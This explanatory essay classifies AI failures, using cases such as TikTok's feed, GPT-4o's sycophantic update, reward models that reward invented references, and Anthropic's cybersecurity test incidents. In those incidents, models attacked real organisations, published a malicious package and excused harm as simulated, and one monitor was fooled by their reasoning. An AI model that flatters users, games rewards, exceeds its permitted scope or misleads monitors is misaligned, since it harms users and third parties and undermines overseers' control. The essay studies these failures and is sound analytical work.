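The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published in November 2026, says the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. The Commission chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as clips about what someone eats in a day. Officials consider these videos harmful mainly when users see them repeatedly.

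If the officials are right that the harm comes from the sequence of videos, checking videos one at a time cannot solve the problem. A score that adds up predicted reactions to each video separately would miss the harm too. The Commission also found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

These findings are preliminary, and the Commission keeps some of its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

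### Flattery in chatbots

A chatbot composes its replies, while a social media feed can only select from posts that people have made. Training can therefore push a chatbot towards whatever wording users reward, including wording no person would have written.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it much more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

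OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT replies to the training reward. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, reports that adding the ratings also weakened the influence of other reward models.

Adding a signal to the reward can make a flattering reply outscore an honest one. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the original reward and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If they make up half, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. This can happen even if each signal is reasonable on its own.

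OpenAI had chances to notice the problem before release. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but their instructions covered tone and style, not sycophancy. The company then ran A/B tests, in which users liked the new version, and released it. These tests were not an independent check because, like the new reward, they relied largely on users' immediate approval.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies as better and were more willing to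 use the model again.

This combination is a problem for developers because the replies that served users badly would also have earned higher ratings and more return visits. But the experiments measured people's intentions shortly after a conversation, so they do not show how people later treated their friends or partners. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rate of flattery has probably changed since.

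The Commission's proposed remedy for TikTok is to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch, but explicit feedback can also mislead, as thumbs-up ratings misled OpenAI in the GPT-4o episode. A considered request, such as asking for fewer videos about dieting, is probably more reliable than an instant reaction to a compliment. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with advice that users come to regret, but not with flattery they never recognize.

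### Whose objective counts

Whether harm from these systems counts as an accident depends on whether the intended objective R* is what the company wants, what users want on reflection, or what would be good for society.

On one reading, tuning for engagement is a specification failure. The company wants satisfied customers but optimizes for engagement because satisfaction is hard to measure. Training then favors outputs that increase engagement, even when they don't satisfy users. The GPT-4o update fits this reading well, because OpenAI withdrew it within days even though it had done well in A/B tests. Facebook's 2018 announcement also fits, since the company said it was willing to have people spend less time on Facebook.

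The other reading is that engagement may be a very accurate measure of what the company wants, because more time on a platform means more advertising. In that case R equals the company's R*, and the system works as the company intends while the harm falls on other people. An official at the European Commission told journalists that the TikTok case was "addressing a business model", which suggests this reading.

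Facebook's documents contain evidence for both. Hagey and Horwitz reported that before the 2018 change, the company was also worried about declining comments and other interactions. Facebook did not want to make the public angrier, and staff later proposed a fix that made the feed less likely to promote posts because of predicted resharing. Facebook applied it to posts about politics and health, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend it if it noticeably reduced the interactions the company was trying to increase.

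According to the Commission, TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments. Martin also cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok kept about 10% of its users as a control group, who did not receive changes meant to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Control groups are a standard way to learn whether a change works. But the company knew of a possible danger and left millions of people exposed to it, so harm in that group would be hard to call unforeseen.

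In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial, and both companies have appealed.

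Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so that part of the verdict is consistent with an accident. The punitive award implies worse conduct, because California law reserves such awards for behavior like consciously disregarding other people's safety. The plaintiff's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, because American law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The verdict is therefore only indirect evidence about ranking algorithms.

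In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay US states and territories up to about $17 billion. The Virginia Attorney General says the states' investigation found that Meta had designed Instagram's features to addict children while documenting the harm internally. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*), so the settlement does not establish what the company intended.

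The terms of Meta's settlement mostly limit how much teenagers use its platforms and do not change the default ranking. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and an option to switch to a feed without personalised ranking. The limit will fall to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. That condition makes sense if Meta fears losing teenagers to rivals, and it suggests that competition might lead a company to keep a harmful metric even if its managers would prefer a better one.

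Thousands of similar lawsuits were still pending in October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people.

European law mostly does not depend on what platforms intend. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, whatever their purpose. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) accused TikTok of failing to assess the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its recommender. TikTok called those findings "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). A law the Commission proposed in September would go further and forbid platforms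 from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

The same ranking can be a specification failure for its users and a success for its owner, so it is clearer to say whose R* is meant than to argue over a single R*. The owner's intention can also change while the software stays the same. Facebook's 2018 weights may well have had effects that nobody at the company wanted. But once its researchers had reported those effects, keeping the weights was a decision, as it would be for a robot maker to keep selling a model it knew broke vases.

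Under either reading, the technical fix is to stop ranking by engagement alone, but the readings differ in who has a reason to make that change. OpenAI withdrew its update because the model's flattery embarrassed the company and annoyed its customers. A platform that profits from the behaviour its metric rewards has much less reason to change the metric unless a court, a regulator or its users make keeping it more expensive.

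## Where the classes overlap

People can agree on what they wanted from a system and still disagree about how it failed. Suppose a cleaning robot leaves most of the dirt in a customer's office because the dirt is under the sofas. One engineer would be right to blame the scoring formula, which counts only visible dirt, and another would also be right to blame the practice office, which had no sofas.

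### Two ways to divide one loss

A small calculation shows when this happens. It is only an illustration with invented scores, not an established test. Let V(R, D) be a policy's average score under objective R on data D. Designers see V(R, train), the score under the written objective in training. They want a high V(R*, deploy), the score under the intended objective in use. The loss to explain is

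V(R, train) − V(R*, deploy)

Both the objective and the data differ between these two scores, and the calculation can change either one first. Changing the objective first gives

[ V(R, train) − V(R*, train) ] + [ V(R*, train) − V(R*, deploy) ]

where the left bracket is the loss from specification and the right bracket is the loss from distribution shift. Changing the data first gives

[ V(R, train) − V(R, deploy) ] + [ V(R, deploy) − V(R*, deploy) ]

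where the loss from shift is on the left and the loss from specification is on the right. The total is the same either way, but the parts may differ.

| Robot or agent | V(R, train) | V(R*, train) | V(R, deploy) | V(R*, deploy) | Objective first | Data first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers stains to hide them | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | Specification 8, shift 0 | Specification 8, shift 0 |
| Runs past the moved coin | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | Specification 0, shift 8 | Specification 0, shift 8 |
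| Ignores dirt under sofas | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | Specification 0, shift 8 | Specification 8, shift 0 |

The robot that covers stains does so in every office, so its loss comes entirely from the specification. The CoinRun agent does badly in the new levels even by its written objective, so its loss comes entirely from distribution shift. For the robot that ignores the sofas, the answer depends on which cause is considered first. All the dirt in the practice office was visible, so the formula looked correct there and the trouble began with the move. But the robot's score under the formula did not fall after the move, which makes the formula look like the only problem.

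The two orders disagree when the gap between R and R* differs between training and deployment. For the sofa robot, the gap grew from 0 to 8. Economists call the average of the two orders the Shapley value, and here it would assign 4 points to each cause. That divides the loss fairly, but it could mislead an engineer into thinking that either repair alone would recover half of it, when the robot needs both. If the maker adds sofas to the practice office but keeps the formula, the robot still gets full marks for cleaning only the visible floor. If the maker corrects the formula but still trains the robot without sofas, the robot gets the same points as before and learns nothing new.

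Designers often know only the two outer numbers, 10 and 2, which are the same for all three systems. Finding V(R*, train) requires inspecting what the system did in training. Finding V(R, deploy) requires computing the written objective in the field, which may be impossible if it relies on information that only a simulator provides. The two middle numbers were missing for Epic's sepsis model, so nobody could tell how much of its loss came from the label and how much from the new hospital.

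### Reward models

A learned reward model is like the sofa robot's formula, because it can be accurate on its training data and wrong elsewhere. Developers usually assume that the difference between two answers' scores determines how likely people are to prefer one of them, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). If r is the score, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

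P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If r is a weighted sum of an answer's features, a comparison gives no information about the weight of a feature that is equal in both answers. Suppose a reward model scores helpfulness with a weight of 2 and invented references with a weight of w. Answer A has a helpfulness of 3 and answer B has 2, and neither contains an invented reference, so r is 2 higher for A and people should prefer A 88% of the time. If no answer in the training data contains an invented reference, w cancels out of every comparison, and w = 3 fits the data exactly as well as w = −3.

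Suppose training happens to settle on w = 3. An honest answer with a helpfulness of 3 scores 6, but a poor answer with a helpfulness of 1 and two invented references scores 2 + 6 = 8. A language model trained to maximise these scores will learn to invent references.

This is reward hacking, because the language model exploits an error in its written objective. It is also distribution shift, because the reward model is scoring a kind of answer that was missing from its training data. Specifically, it is covariate shift, because the answers have changed while people's opinion of any particular answer has not. Manheim and Garrabrant call such a failure extremal Goodhart, which describes the same event in terms of the metric.

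The two-order calculation can give the parts opposite signs. Let D now be the set of answers being scored, and suppose the average answer scores 5 on both R and R* before optimisation, and 10 on R but 2 on R* afterwards. If the objective is changed first, the entire loss of 3 comes from the shift. If the data is changed first, the shift looks like a gain of 5, which is the only change developers see if they watch only the reward model, and the specification accounts for a loss of 8.

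The standard remedy, a KL penalty, treats this specification failure as a distribution shift, because it restricts the new answers but leaves the reward model's errors in place. Developers can instead ask people to compare the optimised model's answers and retrain the reward model on the results. This addresses both the shift and the specification failure, because it gives the reward model new data and changes R.

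Not all reward hacking overlaps with distribution shift in this way. The test in Countdown-Code had a loophole from the start, before any agent had tried to cheat. Agents' behaviour did change during training as they found the loophole, but the test was not learned from data, and a careful reader of its code could have found the fault. The thumbs-up ratings behind OpenAI's flattering update also differ from the example of invented references. If users prefer a flattering answer to an honest one when comparing the two, the error is already in the training data, and more comparisons of the same kind will only make the reward model more confident.

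### Misgeneralised goals and incomplete specifications

Goal misgeneralisation can be seen as a kind of specification failure. A developer communicates a goal through the rewards a system gets and the situations in which it gets them. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the rewards did not distinguish between getting the coin and reaching the end. On this view, the training data are part of the specification, and the specification in CoinRun was incomplete.

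The counterargument is that the reward function was complete. In a level with the coin elsewhere, it would have given the agent no reward for running past the coin, so it would have scored the failure correctly. The designers could fix the problem by moving the coin in some of the training levels, without changing the reward. The maker of the sofa robot can't fix its problem this way, because the robot's formula would reward the bad behaviour in the new office too.

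Much of this disagreement is about how broadly to use the word "specification". Goal misgeneralisation is a specification failure if the word covers everything that tells a system what to do, as it nearly does in the standard for self-driving cars, but not if it covers only the difference between R and R*. The narrow meaning is more useful for choosing a repair, because it separates faults in the reward from gaps in the data.

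The 2016 test of perfect learning and infinite data is similarly ambiguous, because the answer depends on where the data come from. If every level had the coin at the end, even infinite data would never distinguish the two goals, so the objective would appear to be wrong. The objective would appear to be correct if the levels had the coin in every possible place, because the data would then distinguish the goals. Amodei and colleagues presumably meant this more varied data, since they classed distributional shift as a learning problem.

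Some cases have no answer under either meaning. The agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line is one such case if its designers had never decided whether colour or shape mattered. R* then has no value for that choice, so nobody can calculate V(R*, deploy).

### Disturbances and new situations

The difference between a robustness failure and an out-of-distribution failure is a matter of degree. A driving system that mistakes a pedestrian for a post in light mist was probably trained on plenty of similar pictures. If it makes the same mistake in very thick fog, it may have been trained on none. If ten of its million training pictures show fog that thick, such fog is in the training data, but hardly often enough for the system to learn from it.

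A failure's class depends on the training set as well as the input. If one company trains its cars on thick fog and another does not, the same mistake in the same fog is a robustness failure for the first company's car and an out-of-distribution failure for the second's. KataGo's losses in ring positions likewise changed from out-of-distribution failures to robustness failures once its training included plenty of those positions.

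It is often easier to ask whether the original answer is still correct after the input changes. Engineers can add fog to a picture of a bus and keep the label "bus", so they can produce as many training examples as they like without new human judgements. If they add deep water to a recording of a dry road, the recorded driving is no longer correct because the car should now stop, so someone has to supply a new answer.

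A crash in the snow could involve a robustness failure in the software that recognises objects and an out-of-distribution failure in the software that controls the brakes. A pedestrian in snow is still a pedestrian, so the correct output of the recognition software stays the same, but the slippery road changes how the car should brake.

Evidence about one class may also not apply to the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a robustness guarantee may require a threat model, which states the disturbances the guarantee covers, and that natural distribution shift does not imply a threat model.

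### From faulty rewards to wider misbehaviour

A failure of one class during training can cause a failure of another class later. Anthropic's study *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* found that reward hacking learned in flawed training environments can generalise to serious misalignment. Anthropic describes this effect, citing the study, in a September 2026 assessment of its models' behaviour in hacking tests.

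Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to hack rewards, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. Its task was impossible to complete honestly, and the instructions stated that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%). Eight ordinary Claude models, including the standard Opus 4.8, never did.

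In training, this was a specification failure, because the environments rewarded exploits that nobody wanted. In the simulation, the model applied what it had learned to a new kind of situation, so it was also an out-of-distribution failure. But it was not goal misgeneralisation as Shah and colleagues define it, because their definition requires the training feedback to have been correct. Khalifa and colleagues' models showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale, going from cheating at arithmetic puzzles to cheating at ordinary programming.

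The comparison with the standard Opus 4.8 is good evidence that faulty rewards can lead to such attacks. It is weaker evidence about what causes them in practice, because Anthropic trained the variant specifically to hack rewards and made the simulated weaknesses easy to exploit.

### Anthropic's hacking tests

Anthropic's assessment was its second attempt to classify a set of real incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had been taking tests in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But the internet connection was live because of a misunderstanding between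 Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) Anthropic argued that the models had done what the test asked and had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation. Its newest model had also stopped once it realised its target was real.

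By 9 September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its mind, now identifying two alignment problems. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have relied only on what the models had written to make such strong claims about what they believed.

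In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic showed the result of each action in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

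Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, these signs led it to write that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with the public internet always prevented it from publishing the package by the original route.

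The misconfiguration was necessary for all four incidents, since a model without an internet connection could not have reached anybody. But it does not explain why a model attacked what it reached. The UK's AISI, by contrast, turned on internet access deliberately for its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of those tests in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. According to The Record, the institute also accepted part of the responsibility, saying that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree".

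The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack. This is a specification failure in the task, though not in the training reward, and in July Anthropic thought that a clear statement would probably have kept the models off the internet. Its later experiments make this less certain. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it of the permitted scope immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a sentence at the beginning might have had little influence by the end. But the replays started after the model had already chosen its course, and a limit stated at the beginning might have prevented that choice.

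The situation was also new, as Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that always assumed it was in one would usually have been right in training, much like a classifier that labels every animal on sand a camel. Anthropic suggests this may have biased its models towards that assumption. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, and it was right that they were.

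But unfamiliarity does not fully explain the behaviour either. The copies that saw each piece of evidence separately mostly recognised it as real, so the model had the necessary knowledge. A simple reward for biased reasoning also seems unlikely, because the behaviour did not become more common during training. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so the lack of a defined scope explains much of its behaviour. Anthropic had been encouraged in July by the internal model's decision to stop, but that model continued the attack in most replays.

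"Operational failure" is therefore a fair description of how the models got onto the internet, but a poor one of what Mythos 5 did there. AISI (2026) reached a similar position about its own incident, treating the security of the test and the alignment of the model as separate causes that both need to be addressed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, but it had apparently published no findings by early December.

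Researchers still disagree about how much to infer from simulations of these incidents. In Anthropic's recreation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because in all the harmful runs, the models had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure anyway. The investigation found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people, and found similar results in other companies' models.

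The argument is persuasive about the kind of failure, since a model's statement that nothing is real is poor evidence if the model also says this when things are real. But it does not provide a way to estimate how often the failure would occur outside a test.

### Sorting real incidents

Anthropic changed its classification within six weeks, although it had the full records of each run and could question the models. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. People who classify incidents from news reports have much less evidence.

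Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to do this for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm. Experts in machine learning and AI safety recorded what each system was for, how it worked and which technical faults might have caused the failure. They marked each label as "known" or "potential". When a report lacked technical detail, they could draw on similar incidents and general knowledge of the technology.

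The first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, had an average of 3.78 technical causes each. Across all the labels, 51% were only "potential". The share must have been higher for the causes, because a system's purpose is nearly always known. If every purpose label was certain, about 61% of the remaining labels were only potential.

In one incident, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. According to press reports, Arabic dialects are difficult for translation software, and the experts' labels for the incident included "limited training data" and "distributional bias". These are reasonable guesses, but one cannot tell from the press reports whether the system was trained on too few examples of this dialect or learned the wrong patterns from them.

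An incident can have more than one cause, so assigning several does not necessarily mean that the experts were inconsistent. Pittaras and McGregor give the example of a system whose data is biased and which is too opaque for anyone to diagnose the bias. But the experts could create new labels as they worked, which makes it harder to compare one person's choices with another's. Pittaras and McGregor had not yet established consistency at that stage. They planned to treat strong disagreement as a sign that an incident's cause was unclear, and to require a minimum level of agreement in later versions of the data.

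A measure of agreement has to allow for luck. Suppose two people each sort 100 incidents and put 50% in one class, 30% in another and 20% in a third. If they sorted at random, they would agree on 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38% of the incidents. If they actually agree on 70%, a common measure called Cohen's kappa is

(0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.52

This level of agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The calculation also assumes that each incident belongs to exactly one class, whereas the experts needed an average of almost four causes for each. Without figures of this kind, readers can't tell how much a count of accidents in each class reflects the accidents and how much it reflects the judgment of the people who sorted them.

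### Whether the label changes the repair

Anthropic's two classifications came with different plans. In July, the company mostly proposed better containment, including checks on internet connections, closer monitoring and stricter requirements for the firms that supply its tests, and mentioned more training only briefly. In September, it added tests for biased reasoning and recklessness, and increased its efforts to remove training environments that reward bad behaviour. The new label probably did not cause all these changes, since the evidence behind it would have justified them anyway.

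How a failure is classified matters less for containing it. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet, and this is true whether the models were confused, reckless or badly instructed. Waymo similarly kept its cars off freeways without knowing exactly why they drove into closed lanes.

Monitoring depends more on the kind of failure. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. With the reasoning hidden, it flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model. The monitor would have caught that incident only because the model eventually wrote that it had done harm, and it flagged nothing when the reasoning was hidden.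 A company that prepares for one of these failures could therefore choose a monitor that works poorly on the other.

Retraining depends most on the diagnosis, but the most promising repair so far spans more than one class. Anthropic trains models on tasks that cannot be completed legitimately and rewards them only for accepting this without trying to get around the obstacle. These tasks change both the situations that occur in training and the behaviour that earns a reward. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training averaged about 5.2. Further training with more of these tasks lowered the average to 2.8, while the released model averaged 4.1.

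Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. Its employees also found the version without them much more usable. However, that version's rewards penalised unnecessary questions to the user, so the missing tasks may not explain the whole difference in usability. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the tasks out.
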